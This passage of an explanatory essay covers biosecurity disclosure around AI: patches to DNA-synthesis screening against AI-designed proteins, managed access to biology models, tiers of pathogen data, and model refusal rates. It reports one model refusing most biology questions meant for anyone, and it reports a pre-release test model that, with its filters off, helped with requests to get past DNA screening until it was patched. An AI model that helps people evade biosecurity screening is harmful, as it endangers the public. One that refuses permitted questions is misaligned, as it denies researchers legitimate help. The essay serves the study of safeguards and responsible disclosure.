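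Updating DNA screening is still easier than distributing most software patches, because a few dozen companies can protect everybody, whereas a repair to a phone or a router has to reach each device. But while an outdated phone mostly endangers its owner, a DNA maker that never updates its screening endangers people who have no connection with it.

Later tests of the repaired tools were mostly reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on a harder task. Two performed well unchanged, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that the AI tools tested may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. The team again left its data with IBBIS.

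They expect the repair to stop working eventually, though, because screening by resemblance will fail once AI can design working proteins that look very little like anything in nature. Current tools mostly cannot do this. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screening should instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the simplest case. No such system is ready for use. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like the Microsoft study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it tested were already two years old when the paper came out. The bioengineer Drew Endy objected that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes.

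### Access to biology models in 2026

Biologists call structured access "managed access", and much of the 2026 debate is about who should have it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that specialised biological models, unlike general chatbots, can't refuse requests that look malicious, because they process sequences and structures and can't detect what the user intends. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, for example by checking users before giving them access.

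The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is. Vaccine developers need these predictions, but they would also help someone design a worse virus. Carter, who wrote the framework, wants access to depend on how risky each tool is, with published criteria that apply equally to everyone. She also wants funders to offer cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. Otherwise, a university group has little reason to run a checking system when it could just put its model online.

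OpenAI has taken this route with GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. On 29 May 2026 it extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness, as announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how safe such programmes are. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' risk evaluations focus on the public version of a model and cover trusted-access programmes less consistently, even though a model may behave quite differently there.

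Deciding which topics to restrict is also difficult. SecureBio, an American non-profit organisation, tests general models with 542 questions in three groups. It thinks models should answer the most dangerous group for almost no one, the middle group for verified researchers, and the rest for anyone. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, argues that developers should all restrict the same topics, because otherwise a malicious user could collect pieces of an answer from several models.

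In practice, the questions a model refuses change over time. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, found that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of permissible questions to 57% in early November. Some of those questions are deliberately close to the boundary of what is permissible, so a few refusals are understandable. Still, in October the model would have refused a biologist most of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Released findings can reach biologists even when the model's filters stop them from doing the work themselves.

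### Restricting data instead of models

Some researchers want controls to start earlier, with the data used to train biological models. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the last.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of concern; most biological data, with no restrictions |
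| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and medicines |
| 4 | How altered viruses with pandemic potential become worse than natural ones |

The proposal is relevant to the fourth premise, that published outputs do not pass on a model's ability. Another model would learn very little from a software patch, but many biological findings are data it could train on. The lowest restricted level already includes AI-predicted protein structures. A developer that published a large set of its restricted model's results on human viruses could be providing training data for other models, even if each result looked harmless.

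Some evidence suggests that data matter this much. Two well-known biological models did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training. The British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that such filtering works in open protein models and affects little else, but that further training may undo it. Bloomfield and colleagues respond that further training requires the missing data, so controlling those data could make it safer to release models openly. They admit that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn dangerous abilities from the less restricted kinds of data alone.

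For the upper levels they suggest secure computing environments like those that already protect health records. Approved researchers send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check may leave. This is findings-only release applied to a database. It works for health records partly because the checker's task is fairly clear: to make sure nobody can identify a patient. Recognising that a table of results about a virus is dangerous takes far more expertise, and sometimes nobody will know it is dangerous until later.

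Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert who has worked with NTI, thinks withdrawing data already on the internet would be futile and harm public health. She wants controls on the very large datasets that future models will need but nobody has produced yet. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, has called on the federal government to build the system for managing access. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. This would also release the data to anyone waiting to misuse them.

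### What laboratories say about their own models

Companies and their testers also have to decide how much to publish about the biological abilities of AI models themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, found that language models helped people with little training in biology match or beat experts on some computer-based tasks. The paper acknowledges that announcing this could draw the attention of the wrong people, but the researchers published it because concealment would have left governments and biologists unaware of a fast-changing risk. They had a good case, since readers can respond to the general result by tightening safeguards, and an attacker learns little from it except that chatbots are useful. The result also matters for older secrets. If AI supplies the missing expertise, the small groups in the invented example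 have more than a 1% chance of making the discovery, and more of them could act on it.

A flaw in a model's safeguards is much easier to handle, because the developer can repair it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. One version, with its outer filters switched off for the test, rarely refused requests for help in getting past DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), OpenAI received the first findings on 30 October, delivered updated versions on 6 November and put the model on sale on 17 November. SecureBio published its account on 2 December. The versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was never exposed to this gap. The case followed the pattern of coordinated disclosure almost exactly,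 and it took a week, whereas the DNA-screening study took months.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Biological findings can therefore resemble software flaws closely or hardly at all.

| | Software flaw | Flaw in DNA screening | Hazard in a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The maintainer | A few makers of screening tools | Nobody directly; others can develop vaccines, drugs and tests |
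| How fast | 13 days for wolfSSL | One to two weeks for a first repair, about nine months to reach the industry | Usually years |
| How to check it | Run the program | Run the screening software; only a laboratory can confirm that a protein works | Experiments that may create the hazard |
| Who needs the warning | The maintainer, then users | DNA makers and governments | Health agencies and laboratories in many countries |

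Biological findings are also harder to check than software flaws. People discuss this difference least, but it may be the most important one for findings made by AI. Anthropic's reviewers can run a program to see whether a reported flaw is real. If a model predicts that some change would make a virus more dangerous, the direct way to check is to make the virus. Responsible laboratories will often decline, so the prediction stays unconfirmed, and the developer has to decide whether to warn people without knowing if the danger is real. The botulinum case went wrong at the checking step even though the researchers had the organism itself.

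A warning about a pathogen also has no obvious recipient. The developer could tell its own government, as the companies did with their cryptographic findings, and a government can order vaccines or pay for research without explaining why. But governments have run biological weapons programmes, and a state that suspects another of hiding such knowledge may want its own. That would strain the treaty that bans these weapons, which depends on countries trusting one another's research.

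Health agencies abroad would need the warning too. The strongest argument for publishing the H5N1 papers was that people who monitor bird flu, in laboratories all over the world, had to know which changes in the virus to look for. The findings would soon leak if they were shared secretly with that many people, but keeping them within one country would leave out many of the places where an outbreak could begin.
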